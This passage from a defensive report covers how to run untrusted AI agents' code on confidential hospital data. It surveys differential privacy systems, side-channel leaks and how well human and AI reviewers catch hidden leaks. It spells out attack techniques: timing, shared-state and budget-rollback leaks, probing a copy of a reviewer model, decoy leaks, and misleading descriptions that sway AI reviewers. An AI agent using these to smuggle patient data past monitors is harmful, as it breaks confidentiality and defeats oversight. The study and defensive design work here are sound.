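instead of k × e₀, provided e₀ is small. With δ at one in a million, each of the 480 figures could have an ε of about 0.008, and the average error in a count would fall from 480 to about 120. That is a large improvement, but 120 is still too much for most of the hospital's tables.

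The hospital can save more of its privacy budget by planning the results together. In a table that puts each patient in exactly one row, changing one patient's diagnosis affects only two counts, so releasing the whole table uses no more of the budget than releasing two separate counts, however many rows it has. Bailie says that the best approach is to settle all the statistics in advance and release them through one process. But statistical offices often don't know in advance which statistics they will want, and some let users build their own tables. An agent can correct its code on mock data without using any of the budget, but it uses some each time it looks at a real result to decide what to try next.

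These drawbacks have limited what differential privacy has achieved. Dwork and Roth suggested in an influential textbook that differential privacy could make confidential data widely available without restricted facilities or usage agreements. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) concludes that this promise "remains unfulfilled in practice".

### The American ban on noise

In March 2025, NIST published final guidelines to help organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy, which it described as relatively mature but lacking standards. The dispute reached official US policy on 4 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited noise in all new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening (rounding figures or merging groups) the preferred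 method and lets the agencies withhold figures only as a last resort.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that adding noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban on noise also covers older methods such as swapping records between areas. The bureau says that coarsening and withholding data can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. It plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029.

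Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers also signed, argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Her example is a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency merges categories so that every published total covers two businesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the totals are 30 employees for the first town, 25 for the bottling companies, and 35 for the publicly owned businesses, which are the first town's brewery and the second town's bottling company. Then 30 + 35 − 25 = 40 is twice the number of employees at the first town's brewery, so a reader can work out that it has 20, even though merging the categories removed useful detail.

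In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), APDU, an association of people who use public data, also expects the order to lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. It reports that the order has already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. The Census Bureau says it is working to minimise delays.

Desfontaines partly explains the objections to noise. The 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures, but the bureau was also more open about errors, so researchers could no longer ignore them. The political dispute had begun earlier. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Alabama officials sued to block the new protections in a case that was dropped, and that a conservative legal group later sued to force the release of new 2020 results.

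The ban does not undermine the mathematics, and its supporters' main concern is the accuracy of tables that honest officials produce. Coarsening is a poor substitute when an untrusted agent writes the program. If the hospital rounds counts to the nearest ten, the program can report 214 when patient 4,721 doesn't have the rare diagnosis and 215 when she does. The published figure will be 210 or 220, and the accomplice will know her diagnosis for certain.

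The order still allows noise in the setting closest to this one, where outside researchers work on confidential records in the federal statistical research data centres. They may still use other methods of protection in their own reports if they state that the views are theirs and not the bureau's.

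## Running untrusted code under differential privacy

To protect a result with noise, a data holder has to know how much one patient can change it. One patient can change a count by at most 1. For a program that an agent wrote, there may be no way to find the limit, because the program might calculate an average, or it might print a million whenever one patient has a rare diagnosis. A system can still guarantee differential privacy, without anyone having to understand the program, if it controls what data the program receives and limits what it can output.

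### Sample-and-aggregate

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced a general method for this, sample-and-aggregate, in 2007. For the hospital's 10,000 patients, it could work like this:

1. The hospital's software splits the patients at random into 100 blocks of 100.
2. It runs the agent's program on each block separately, and no run can communicate with another.
3. Each run returns one number. The software raises any number below 0 to 0 and lowers any number above 100 to 100, which programmers call clamping.
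4. The software averages the 100 numbers.
5. It adds noise to the average and releases only the result.

Each patient is in one block, so changing one patient's record can change only one of the 100 answers. That answer can move by at most 100, so the average can move by at most 100/100 = 1. The hospital therefore needs to add only as much noise as it would for a count.

Suppose the agent's program returns 100 if its block contains patient 4,721 and she has the rare diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. Before noise is added, the average would be 1 if she has the diagnosis and 0 if she doesn't. The noise hides this difference as well as it would in a count, so at ε = 0.1 an accomplice could guess her diagnosis only slightly better than chance. No other program the agent could write would reveal more.

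All of a patient's rows have to go into the same block. If the hospital keeps one row per admission and splits the rows at random, a patient with ten admissions could be in ten blocks and move the average by 10, far more than the noise can hide.

### Which analyses this ruins

The method adds far more noise than a simple average needs. With stays capped at 30 days, the hospital's own code could release the average stay at ε = 0.1 with an average error of 0.03 days. Sample-and-aggregate must assume that one patient could change the program's answer for a whole block from 0 to 30, so its average error is 3 days, on a true average of 5.2.

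Using more blocks reduces the noise but gives each run fewer patients to work with. This makes the method useless for several kinds of analysis:

- **Rare conditions.** The 7 patients with the rare diagnosis are in at most 7 blocks, so a program that studies their treatment finds nobody to study in at least 93.
- **Extremes.** The patient who stayed 340 days is in one block. The average of the longest stays in 100 blocks is not the longest stay in the hospital.
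- **Detailed models.** A regression with 40 coefficients is unreliable on 100 patients, and averaging a hundred unreliable fits does not necessarily produce a good one.
- **Links between patients.** A program can't trace an infection from one patient to another if they are in different blocks.

The method suits results that a random sample of 100 patients is enough to estimate fairly well, such as the median age or the relationship between age and length of stay.

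### PINQ, Airavat and GUPT

PINQ (McSherry 2009, *Privacy Integrated Queries*) is the most restrictive of the three best-known systems that let outside analysts query data under differential privacy. Analysts build queries from approved operations, such as filtering, grouping and joining tables, and can extract only noisy results. Its core is only 613 lines of code, so an expert could plausibly check all of it.

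PINQ tracks how much each operation can magnify one record's effect. Filtering doesn't magnify it, but grouping can double it, because adding a patient to a group replaces the old group with a new one. If an agent groups records and then requests a count at ε = 0.1, PINQ deducts 0.2 from the privacy budget. In a test on web search logs, counts at ε = 0.1 had a typical error of about 14. That is negligible for a count of roughly 357,000, the number of users who had searched for "google" once, but it is larger than a count of 9.

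Analysts need no expertise in privacy to use PINQ, but McSherry writes that its mathematical guarantees hold only if analysts use the system as intended. PINQ therefore also assumes that analysts are honest but curious.

Airavat (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) allows analysts more freedom. It is built on MapReduce, which processes large datasets in two stages. First, a "mapper" takes one record at a time and produces values from it. Then a "reducer" combines the values, for example by adding them up. The analyst can write any mapper but has to choose a reducer from a trusted set.

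The analyst declares in advance the range of values the mapper can produce, such as 0 to 30 for lengths of stay. If the mapper returns 1,000 for patient 4,721, Airavat replaces it with a value inside the range, and the reducer adds enough noise to hide a difference of 30. The analyst also has to name the rows of the output table in advance, because otherwise a mapper could use a patient number as a row name.

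Noise alone would not stop a mapper from saving records to a file or sending them over the network. Airavat therefore runs the mapper under mandatory access control, a set of operating-system rules that the program cannot override. The data holder doesn't have to trust the mapper but must trust the reducers, the operating system, the modified Java software that runs the mapper, and the cloud provider.

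On a cluster of 100 rented machines, these protections made programs up to about 32% slower. Accuracy was respectable for modest privacy budgets. A document classifier needed an ε above 0.6 to reach 95%, and a clustering method exceeded 90% once ε was above 0.5. The main restriction is that a mapper can access only one record at a time, so it can't fit an unusual model or compare patients with one another.

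*GUPT* (Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, 2012) removes that restriction by using sample-and-aggregate. It assumes that the analyst's program may be malicious and treats the program as a black box. The data holder doesn't need to have seen the source code, and the program can already be finished, as long as it runs on any subset of the records. The data holder has to trust only itself and whoever hosts the system.

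Mohan and colleagues tested GUPT on a dataset of 26,733 chemical compounds, using standard software to predict which ones cause cancer. The software was right 94% of the time on the full data and 75% to 80% under GUPT. Most of the loss came from splitting the data, since the software was right only 82% of the time on a single block even without noise. They expect this loss to shrink for larger datasets. Isolating the code slowed a clustering program by only 1.26%. But the prediction test used ε from about 2 to 10, far more than a hospital should allow an agent it does not trust.

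Both Airavat and GUPT work badly if the agent declares the wrong range, which an agent that has seen only mock data could easily do. If it declares that average stays lie between 0 and 1, GUPT clamps every block's answer to 1 and releases a figure near 1. Airavat gives no warning, by design, because a warning would itself depend on the records. GUPT partly addresses the problem by letting the agent declare a loose range and using half the query's ε to estimate a tighter one.

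### Leaks that bypass the noise

The differential privacy guarantee covers only what falls under the formal definition of the result. An analyst may be able to observe other things, such as how long the program ran. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan found three such side channels in PINQ and some of them in Airavat (*Differential Privacy Under Fire*, 2011).

A program can leak private data through its running time. For example, it can return 0 for every patient but pause for an hour if patient 4,721 has a rare diagnosis. The delay reveals her diagnosis with certainty, even though the released figure is only 0 plus noise. A simple time limit does not solve this, because the program can also signal by finishing early or by filling the memory so that later steps run slowly.

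The second is shared state, meaning anything the program remembers from one record to the next. Suppose the program returns 0 for every patient up to and including patient 4,721, then returns 1 for each later patient if she has the diagnosis and 0 if she doesn't. If about 5,000 patients come after her, the total is about 5,000 if she has the diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The system has added only enough noise to hide a change of 1, so the total clearly reveals whether she has it.

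The third is the privacy budget. In PINQ, a program could run an extra query whenever it found a particular diagnosis. The analyst could then tell whether the diagnosis was there by checking how much of the budget was left.

McSherry had anticipated some of these problems and designed PINQ to rewrite submitted code into a safer form. But the version that Haeberlen and colleagues attacked did not include the rewriting step, and its download page warned against using it for serious work. Airavat fixed the amount of privacy budget each query would use before it ran, so a query could not leak information through its budget use. It also stopped mappers from storing shared values, but if one tried, it marked the whole query as "not differentially private". A mapper could therefore try to store a value only when it found the diagnosis, and the analyst would learn from the mark whether the diagnosis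 was there.

Roy and colleagues, who designed Airavat, knew that a program could leak information by running forever, but they considered this tolerable because it leaks only one bit per run. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that Airavat's protection may be good enough for analysts who are careless but not malicious. It is not good enough for an untrusted agent, because one bit can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

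### How Fuzz closed the three channels

Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to close all three channels. Analysts write in a language without shared variables, so a program can't carry anything from one record to the next. Before the program runs, Fuzz calculates from the code alone how much of the privacy budget it will use, so the records can't affect the amount deducted.

Fuzz hides the running time by giving the code a fixed time slot for each record. If the code finishes early, Fuzz waits for the slot to end, and if it runs over, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value the analyst chose in advance. The default lies within the range the noise already covers, so stopping the code reveals no more than an ordinary answer would. Fuzz also clears the memory after each record so one record can't slow down the next.

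The team tested Fuzz with programs that tried to reveal whether one person was in a web server's log. The table shows how long four of these programs took to run with and without that person in the data.

| How the program signals | Unprotected, person present | Unprotected, person absent | Fuzz, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a lot of memory | 1.961 s | 0.317 s | 1.101 s |
| Leaving memory to clean up | 1.567 s | 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
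| Pausing | 1.621 s | 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Finishing early | 26.378 s | 26.384 s | 1.101 s |

Under Fuzz, the running times in the two cases differed by less than a millionth of a second. The protection made ordinary analyses 2.5 to 6.8 times slower, but the slowest took under 13 seconds on 10,000 records.

GUPT closes the same channels without requiring a special programming language. It isolates each run, manages the privacy budget itself, and gives every block of data a fixed amount of processing time.

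Fuzz assumes that the analyst connects over a network and can't run anything else on the same machine. An agent that works from mock data outside the hospital meets this assumption. A model installed inside the protected environment might not, because it could observe how busy the processor was while its program ran.

If output checkers release results hours or days later, an outside agent can't tell how long a program took unless the hospital also sends it a job log. This delay removes much of the timing problem, though that isn't its purpose. It doesn't help if the hospital tells the agent that a program never finished.

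In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015), Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues exploited a timing leak in Fuzz itself. Processors are very slow at arithmetic on certain numbers extremely close to zero. On one processor, an ordinary multiplication took 4 clock cycles, while one involving such a number took more than 200. A malicious program could finish within its time slot and return one of these numbers, which then slowed down Fuzz's own trusted arithmetic.

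The team wrote a replacement arithmetic library in which each operation takes a fixed time. Addition takes 15 cycles and multiplication takes 43, which is slower than normal but acceptable. The attack shows how hard these systems are to get right. Fuzz's designers had set out to prevent timing leaks, but they protected only the untrusted code and not the trusted code that handled its answers.

### Noise that reveals itself

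The software that draws the noise can also leak. A computer can store only some decimal numbers exactly, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers get larger. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a computer subtracts y from an unknown number and gets 0.1234567890004. If the only possible values of y are 0, 2,000 and 20,000, this result reveals that y is 0, because the computer can't store 2000.1234567890004 or 20000.1234567890004 exactly.

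Noisy results can reveal the true value in a similar way. The software can produce some figures by adding noise to a true count of 6 but not to a count of 7. Anyone who examines the last digits of such a figure can rule out 7, although the guarantee requires both counts to remain possible.

Ilya Mironov discovered this problem in Laplace noise, and Jin and colleagues later extended the attack to Gaussian noise, which developers often use to train machine-learning models privately. When they attacked such training, they could tell whether a particular record was in a batch of training data, with a success rate of up to 92.56%. The flaw affected widely used software, including the numerical library NumPy and Facebook's privacy library Opacus. Opacus's developers proposed a fix after the team reported the flaw.

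One proposed remedy was to use whole-number noise. But the usual methods generate it by simulating coin tosses until one comes up heads, so larger values take longer to draw. Someone who can time the draw can estimate the noise and subtract it. This attack succeeded up to 99.65% of the time against sums protected with whole-number noise. A hospital could avoid this by drawing noise values in advance, so that how long each draw takes is unrelated to any particular release.

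These flaws matter for any data holder that adds noise, even one that lets analysts request only simple counts. But an agent that can submit programs and receive exact-looking decimals has more opportunities to exploit them. Established, well-tested noise software is safer than anything the hospital writes itself.

### Restoring an old budget

A privacy budget also fails if someone can reset it. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. In a rollback, an attacker restores a copy of the budget from before the latest queries. In a fork, the attacker starts several copies of the system, each with the full budget.

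Suppose a budget of 1 allows ten counts at ε = 0.1, each with a typical error of about 14 patients. If someone restores the budget 99 times, the agent can request the same count 1,000 times. Averaging the answers reduces the typical error to less than half a patient, so the noise no longer protects anyone.

The team compared nine existing systems. Most either kept the privacy budget only in working memory, where a crash would erase it, or did not track a total. Only PySyft saved the budget permanently, but it had no protection against someone restoring an old copy.

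ElephantDP is designed for cases where the company hosting the data may collude with the analyst. It runs the privacy software in a sealed area of the processor that the host can't read, and a separate group of protected machines keeps track of the latest privacy budget. ElephantDP records both the new budget and the answer before sending the answer. Otherwise, if it crashed after sending an answer but before recording it, the analyst could get a second answer with fresh noise and average the two. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an unprotected version.

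A hospital that runs its own servers may not need all of this, since an outside agent can't normally restore its backups. But staff could accidentally reset a privacy budget while recovering from a crash, and an agent with administrator rights could do it on purpose. At a minimum, the hospital should keep the budget somewhere that neither the agent nor a routine backup can overwrite.

### Counting time as part of the result

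In recent theoretical work, the privacy guarantee must also cover running time. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) study programs whose result and running time together satisfy differential privacy in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*. An analyst could time every run of such a program exactly and still learn almost nothing about any one person.

If the hospital publishes an upper limit on its number of patients, it can make every run take as long as the slowest possible one. It can also add a random delay to each run. Because a delay can't make a run shorter, random delays provide only the weaker guarantee, with a δ above zero.

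The hard case is a dataset whose size is secret and has no known limit. Ratliff and Vadhan proved that a program with a δ of zero must then sometimes give a useless answer. For example, a program that estimates the number of records may finish almost at once on an empty dataset, and it can give only a limited number of answers in that time. To hide the size, it must have some chance of finishing just as quickly on a huge dataset and giving one of the same answers, all of which would be far too low.

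How often the program must return a useless answer depends on the computer. If the program knows the dataset's size from the start and can draw large random numbers in a single step, the chance of a useless answer can shrink quickly as the dataset grows. Otherwise, the chance can be very small but does not approach zero as the dataset grows. The proof measures time in basic instructions rather than seconds, so it does not cover delays from a real processor's hardware.

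Most hospitals can avoid the problem by publishing an upper limit on the number of patients in their records, such as 20,000, which would rarely harm anyone. This doesn't work for a dataset whose size is itself sensitive, such as a register of people under investigation.

### Allowing only built-in analyses

PSI, a system for sharing social science data, offers a small set of common statistics with the noise built in, rather than accepting programs (Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues, 2018, *PSI (Ψ)*). It is meant for researchers who are not programmers, mainly to let them explore a restricted dataset before applying for full access. An application can take months of work, and the researcher may then find that the dataset has too few people of the right kind.

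Built-in statistics can also be more accurate. In the earlier example of the average stay, the hospital's own code needed only a hundredth as much noise as sample-and-aggregate. Gaboardi and colleagues point out that GUPT can use only sample-and-aggregate, while PSI can use whichever private method is best for each statistic.

The choice also has security benefits. Boenisch, Munz and colleagues (2021), in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, note that PINQ and Airavat effectively gave attackers a whole programming language. A user of PSI can't write a program that pauses when it finds a particular patient. PSI still depends on software that adds noise correctly and a privacy budget that nobody can reset.

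PSI resembles a menu of pre-reviewed functions such as DataSHIELD's, but it also puts a formal limit on what someone can learn by combining the answers. An untrusted agent can still do many analyses with such a menu, because it can quickly rewrite them as a series of counts, averages and standard regressions, though it can't use the menu for a new method.

### Validation servers and language models

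A validation server lets researchers develop an analysis on artificial records and then run it on the confidential ones. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, has been developing one for US tax data with the Internal Revenue Service. This is similar to having an agent work from mock data, except that the server adds noise to the results.

A server of this kind could let researchers prepare the data with their own code and then calculate the final tables itself. The preparation has to treat each taxpayer separately for the noise to be sufficient. Otherwise, the code could copy one taxpayer's income into every record, and noise designed to hide one person's contribution would be too small. The server therefore needs either a restriction like Airavat's, where the code processes one record at a time, or isolated blocks like GUPT's.

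Google has applied the first approach to language models. The model processes people's text using a prompt that analysts may change, and a fixed aggregation step adds the noise. The model takes the place of Airavat's mapper, so nobody has to check whether a new prompt is safe.

The hospital could have a model read each patient's notes and assign the patient to one of ten reasons for admission. An agent might change the prompt so the model chooses "fall" for patient 4,721 only if she has the rare diagnosis. That would alter at most two counts by 1 each, and the noise would hide the difference. The hospital would have to fix the list of reasons in advance, since a model that could create its own categories might include her diagnosis in a category name. It would also have to make sure the model processed each patient's notes separately, because carrying information from one patient to the next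 would bring back the shared-state leak.

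## Measuring how often reviewers catch a leak

Noise and isolation limit a leak even if nobody notices it, but a data holder that releases exact results depends on its reviewers to catch leaks. The catch rate is the share of leaking submissions that a reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest submissions that the reviewer stops. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because one who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

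A hospital can't tell from its ordinary records how often its reviewers catch a leak. The records show what the reviewers rejected, but a hidden leak that got through looks like a legitimate result. To measure the catch rate, the hospital has to plant leaking programs among legitimate ones without telling the reviewers which are which. Someone who knows how each planted program hides data should then try to recover that data from whatever the reviewers release, because a program that passes review but reveals nothing has done no harm.

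### What a perfect score shows

Suppose the hospital plants 60 leaking programs and a reviewer catches them all. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^60, which is about 5% when m is 4.9%. So with 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out only miss rates above about 5%.

If reviewers catch every planted leak, dividing 3 by the number of leaks gives an approximate upper limit on their miss rate. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 planted leaks without a miss, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

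A miss rate of 5% is high if an agent can keep trying. If it makes 50 leaking submissions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The reviewer would also catch about 47 of the 50 submissions. If the hospital banned the agent after the first catch, the agent would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, because its first submission would have to get through. But under the same rule, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest agent that made 50 submissions would have a 64% chance of being banned.

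### Most alarms are false when leaks are rare

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 submissions, of which 10 leak. A reviewer catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 2% of the other submissions.

| | Leaking | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About one alarm in 23 is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the hospital spends about 100 hours on false ones. Staff who have dismissed 20 in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

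A real scan, described in *MalTotal* (2026), did better. Software searched 120,000 code repositories for malicious programs and flagged 1,553. People checked all of these and found 502 false alarms, so two-thirds of the alarms were real. Many of the false alarms were legitimate tools that behave like malicious ones, such as remote-control software. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.4%, and nearly 1% of the repositories turned out to be malicious, compared with 0.1% of the submissions in the hospital example. At the same false-alarm rate, the hospital would have about 42 false alarms alongside its 9 real ones. The number of malicious repositories the software missed is unknown, because people checked only the ones it flagged.

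### An agent that submits its best attempt

An average catch rate is informative only if real leaks resemble the planted ones. Suppose the hospital plants ten kinds of leak in equal numbers, and its reviewer always catches nine kinds but always misses the tenth. The average catch rate is 90%, but the reviewer would never stop an agent that used only the tenth kind.

An agent can look for that weakness by learning from rejections or, if the reviewer is a publicly available language model, by testing programs on its own copy of the model. If one in 20 leaking programs gets past the copy, the agent needs about 20 attempts to find one that does, and the hospital sees only that program.

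*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which attackers kept revising the descriptions they submitted with their code, and eventually got 32 of 33 real security flaws past automated reviewers. A hospital should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of leak separately, and measure it again after attackers have had a fixed number of tries.

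### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If two reviewers each miss 10% of leaks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of leaks get past both. But if each misses 10 of 100 planted leaks and 8 of those are the same, 8 leaks get past both, and the second reviewer catches only 2 of the 10 that the first missed.

Two copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of changes to other models and looked for signs of tampering. Its false alarms depended more on the page than on chance, so a second reading would often repeat them. Five of the seven pages it wrongly passed contained only one or two lines of evidence. A program that hides a single diagnosis may leave equally little evidence.

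Data holders that use two output checkers could measure how often the checkers disagree. At OpenSAFELY, both checkers grade the same files, but the Bennett Institute's published figures cover only speed and volume, not agreement. The SACRO statement suggests tracking how often the first checker stops an output. That number combines real catches with false alarms, so it doesn't measure the rate of either.

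*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, reports little evidence or agreement on how to measure output checking. Among other measures, it suggests counting the outputs that one checker missed and another caught. A data holder can use such counts to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose the first checker finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second checker found 12 of the first checker's 20, or 60%. If the second checker's 15 are also 60% of all the problems, there are 25 in total. The two found 23 between them, so they probably missed 2. This estimate is too low if the checkers tend to miss the same problems, and it can't reveal a kind of leak that neither ever notices.

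The guide recommends that the second checker look only at what the first has passed. This saves time, but the data holder never learns whether the second checker would have caught the problems the first found. The guide also warns that the second checker may become over-confident. The guide assumes that researchers are honest, as does the output-checking guidance described earlier.

A data holder learns mostly about visible mistakes from rejected outputs. At OpenSAFELY, about 20% of rejected outputs have low counts that the researcher failed to mask properly. Methods for evaluating automated checkers were also at an early stage in 2023, when one of the aims of a DARE UK interest group was to establish them.

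### An experiment with human code reviewers

Software security has better evidence, because researchers can plant a flaw and count how many reviewers find it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. The first was a leak that wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database returned an error. The second was an outdated method of scrambling passwords.

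| Instructions | Number of reviewers | Found the leak | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers without security instructions found the leak. That person worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive information in logs. Others said they had focused on the code's structure or had assumed someone else would check its security.

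Two other groups also received a checklist. One group's had 22 general questions, and the other's had 7 questions chosen to fit this code. Neither group did significantly better than the one that was only told to look for security problems. A hospital would therefore gain more from telling its reviewers to look for leaks than from giving them a longer checklist.

Even with that instruction, more than half missed a plainly visible leak. Specialists may do much better, since two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. But the experiment was easier than a hospital's task in one respect, because writing a password to a log is wrong in almost any program, while reordering a table's rows may be harmless.

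### Language models and plainly visible leaks

Language models are good at finding secrets that nobody has tried to hide. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested them on material from the source files of preprints, which are research papers posted before formal publication. GPT-5 found all 50 login credentials with 3 false alarms, and 42 of 44 pieces of personal information with 16 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 found every item in both categories but raised 10 false alarms about personal information. With a perfect score on only 44 items, the true miss rate could still be almost 7%.

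Models do less well when they have to judge what code is for. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models often treated common operations, such as requesting a web page or writing a file, as signs of an attack, and tended to miss signs that depended on knowledge from outside the code. A program that leaks through a hospital table may contain only ordinary operations, so to catch the leak, the reviewer has to know which operation the analysis doesn't need.

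Liu and Gao also found that judging code was harder than describing it. When a DeepSeek model described short Python programs, all 337 of its checkable statements about their structure were correct. But when it compared 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and its repaired version, it judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs.

The test closest to privacy review is *AndroByte* (2025), which used language models to trace personal data through phone apps and find where it leaked. When several leaks came from the same piece of code, the system counted them as one. An agent could exploit a similar weakness by including an obvious leak for the reviewer to find and a subtle one that would remain after the first was fixed.

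### Persuasion by the submitted text

An agent submits an explanation with its program, and that explanation can change the reviewer's verdict. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 1,062 code changes that brought back security flaws developers had already fixed. Each change came with a misleading description written in one of 15 styles.

The reviewing models often approved a change with one description and rejected the same change with another. GLM-5 wrongly approved some changes described in the style that worked best against it, but rejected more than 80% of those changes when they came with other descriptions. It could therefore recognise the danger in most of them, but approved them because of how they were described. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most of the changes whatever the description, while some weaker models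 rejected fewer than 40% with the most misleading styles.

The reviewers would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws than these rates suggest. Melo and colleagues kept only changes that had fooled at least one of two small models, and they didn't tell the reviewers to look for security problems. But they included no honest changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

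False reassurance from a tool can have a similar effect. Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations notes from a program that analyses code. When a note wrongly listed a safety check as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check. A hospital's AI reviewer might likewise check a table less carefully after ACRO, the automated checking tool, had given it a "pass".

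Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Liu and Gao also cite a study in which hiding comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them, and another in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. The effect of misleading comments varies with the model and the text.

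People can be persuaded too. Melo and colleagues describe a human reviewer who worried that some code would leak sensitive data, and the developer overcame the objection by saying the design was deliberate. None of these experiments tested people and models on the same persuasive submissions, so they don't show whether people or models are easier to mislead. The hospital can protect both by having them judge the code before they read the explanation.

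### Cost and speed

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports the times reviewers recorded for 75 requests to release results. About 55% of the requests took less than ten minutes. The median request contained five files, so a ten-minute review of a request that size would average two minutes per file.

The language model that looked for tampering took a median of 11.7 seconds per review and read about 8,500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At GPT-5's October 2025 price of $1.25 per million tokens, reading that much would cost about one cent. For 10,000 submissions, the model would need about 33 hours, and the reading would cost about $100. Two people who each spent ten minutes on every submission would need more than 3,000 hours between them. The tasks are different, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison is still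 useful.

The low price also helps an attacker, who can practise against the same model for a cent a try. A hospital that uses a model to screen everything should still have people read a random sample of what it passes, because otherwise nobody would discover what the model misses.

### A test for leaks through permitted results

No published test appears to measure how often reviewers catch data hidden in correct-looking tables or other permitted results. Researchers in AI control run related exercises in which one model hides a flaw in code and another tries to find it. A hospital could adapt the idea as follows:

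1. **Create a secret.** The hospital builds a file of 10,000 invented patients and gives 100 of them a yes/no marker at random. Nobody can guess the markers from the other data, and no real patient is at risk.
2. **Write programs in pairs.** One team writes honest analyses and a leaking version of each. The leaks cover row order, final digits, false figures, misleading data cleaning and combinations of several tables, including any that automated attack searches find. With 60 leaks of each kind, a perfect score would rule out a miss rate above 5% for that kind.
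3. **Add enough honest programs.** If reviewers flag 20 of 1,000 honest programs, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. A smaller number would give a much vaguer answer.
4. **Keep the reviewers blind.** They know that tests take place, but not which programs leak or how many. Some see the agent's explanation and others see only the code.
5. **Record their reasons.** A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the leak. If the reviewer objects to the layout instead, the agent can fix the layout and resubmit.
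6. **Try to recover the secret.** A receiver who knows the hidden code reads the released results and guesses the 100 markers. About 50 correct guesses would mean that nothing got out, while 90 would mean that about 53 bits did.
7. **Let the attackers adapt.** They see each decision and can revise a rejected program up to 20 times.

The hospital should run the test with code review alone, with output checking alone and with both. It should also repeat the test with its rounding and fixed formats switched on, since these may destroy a hidden message that every reviewer missed. It should keep the planted programs private, because a model that has seen them in training could recognise them without being any better at finding new leaks.

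Human reviewers are hard to test under realistic conditions. If one submission in 100 contains a leak, a test with 60 planted leaks needs 6,000 submissions. OpenSAFELY received 447 release requests in the 16 months to October 2022, and later about 40 a month. At that later rate, 6,000 would take more than 12 years. An AI could review them all in less than a day. To test people, the hospital would have to make leaks far more common than they are in practice, which would probably make the reviewers more alert and their measured catch rate too high.
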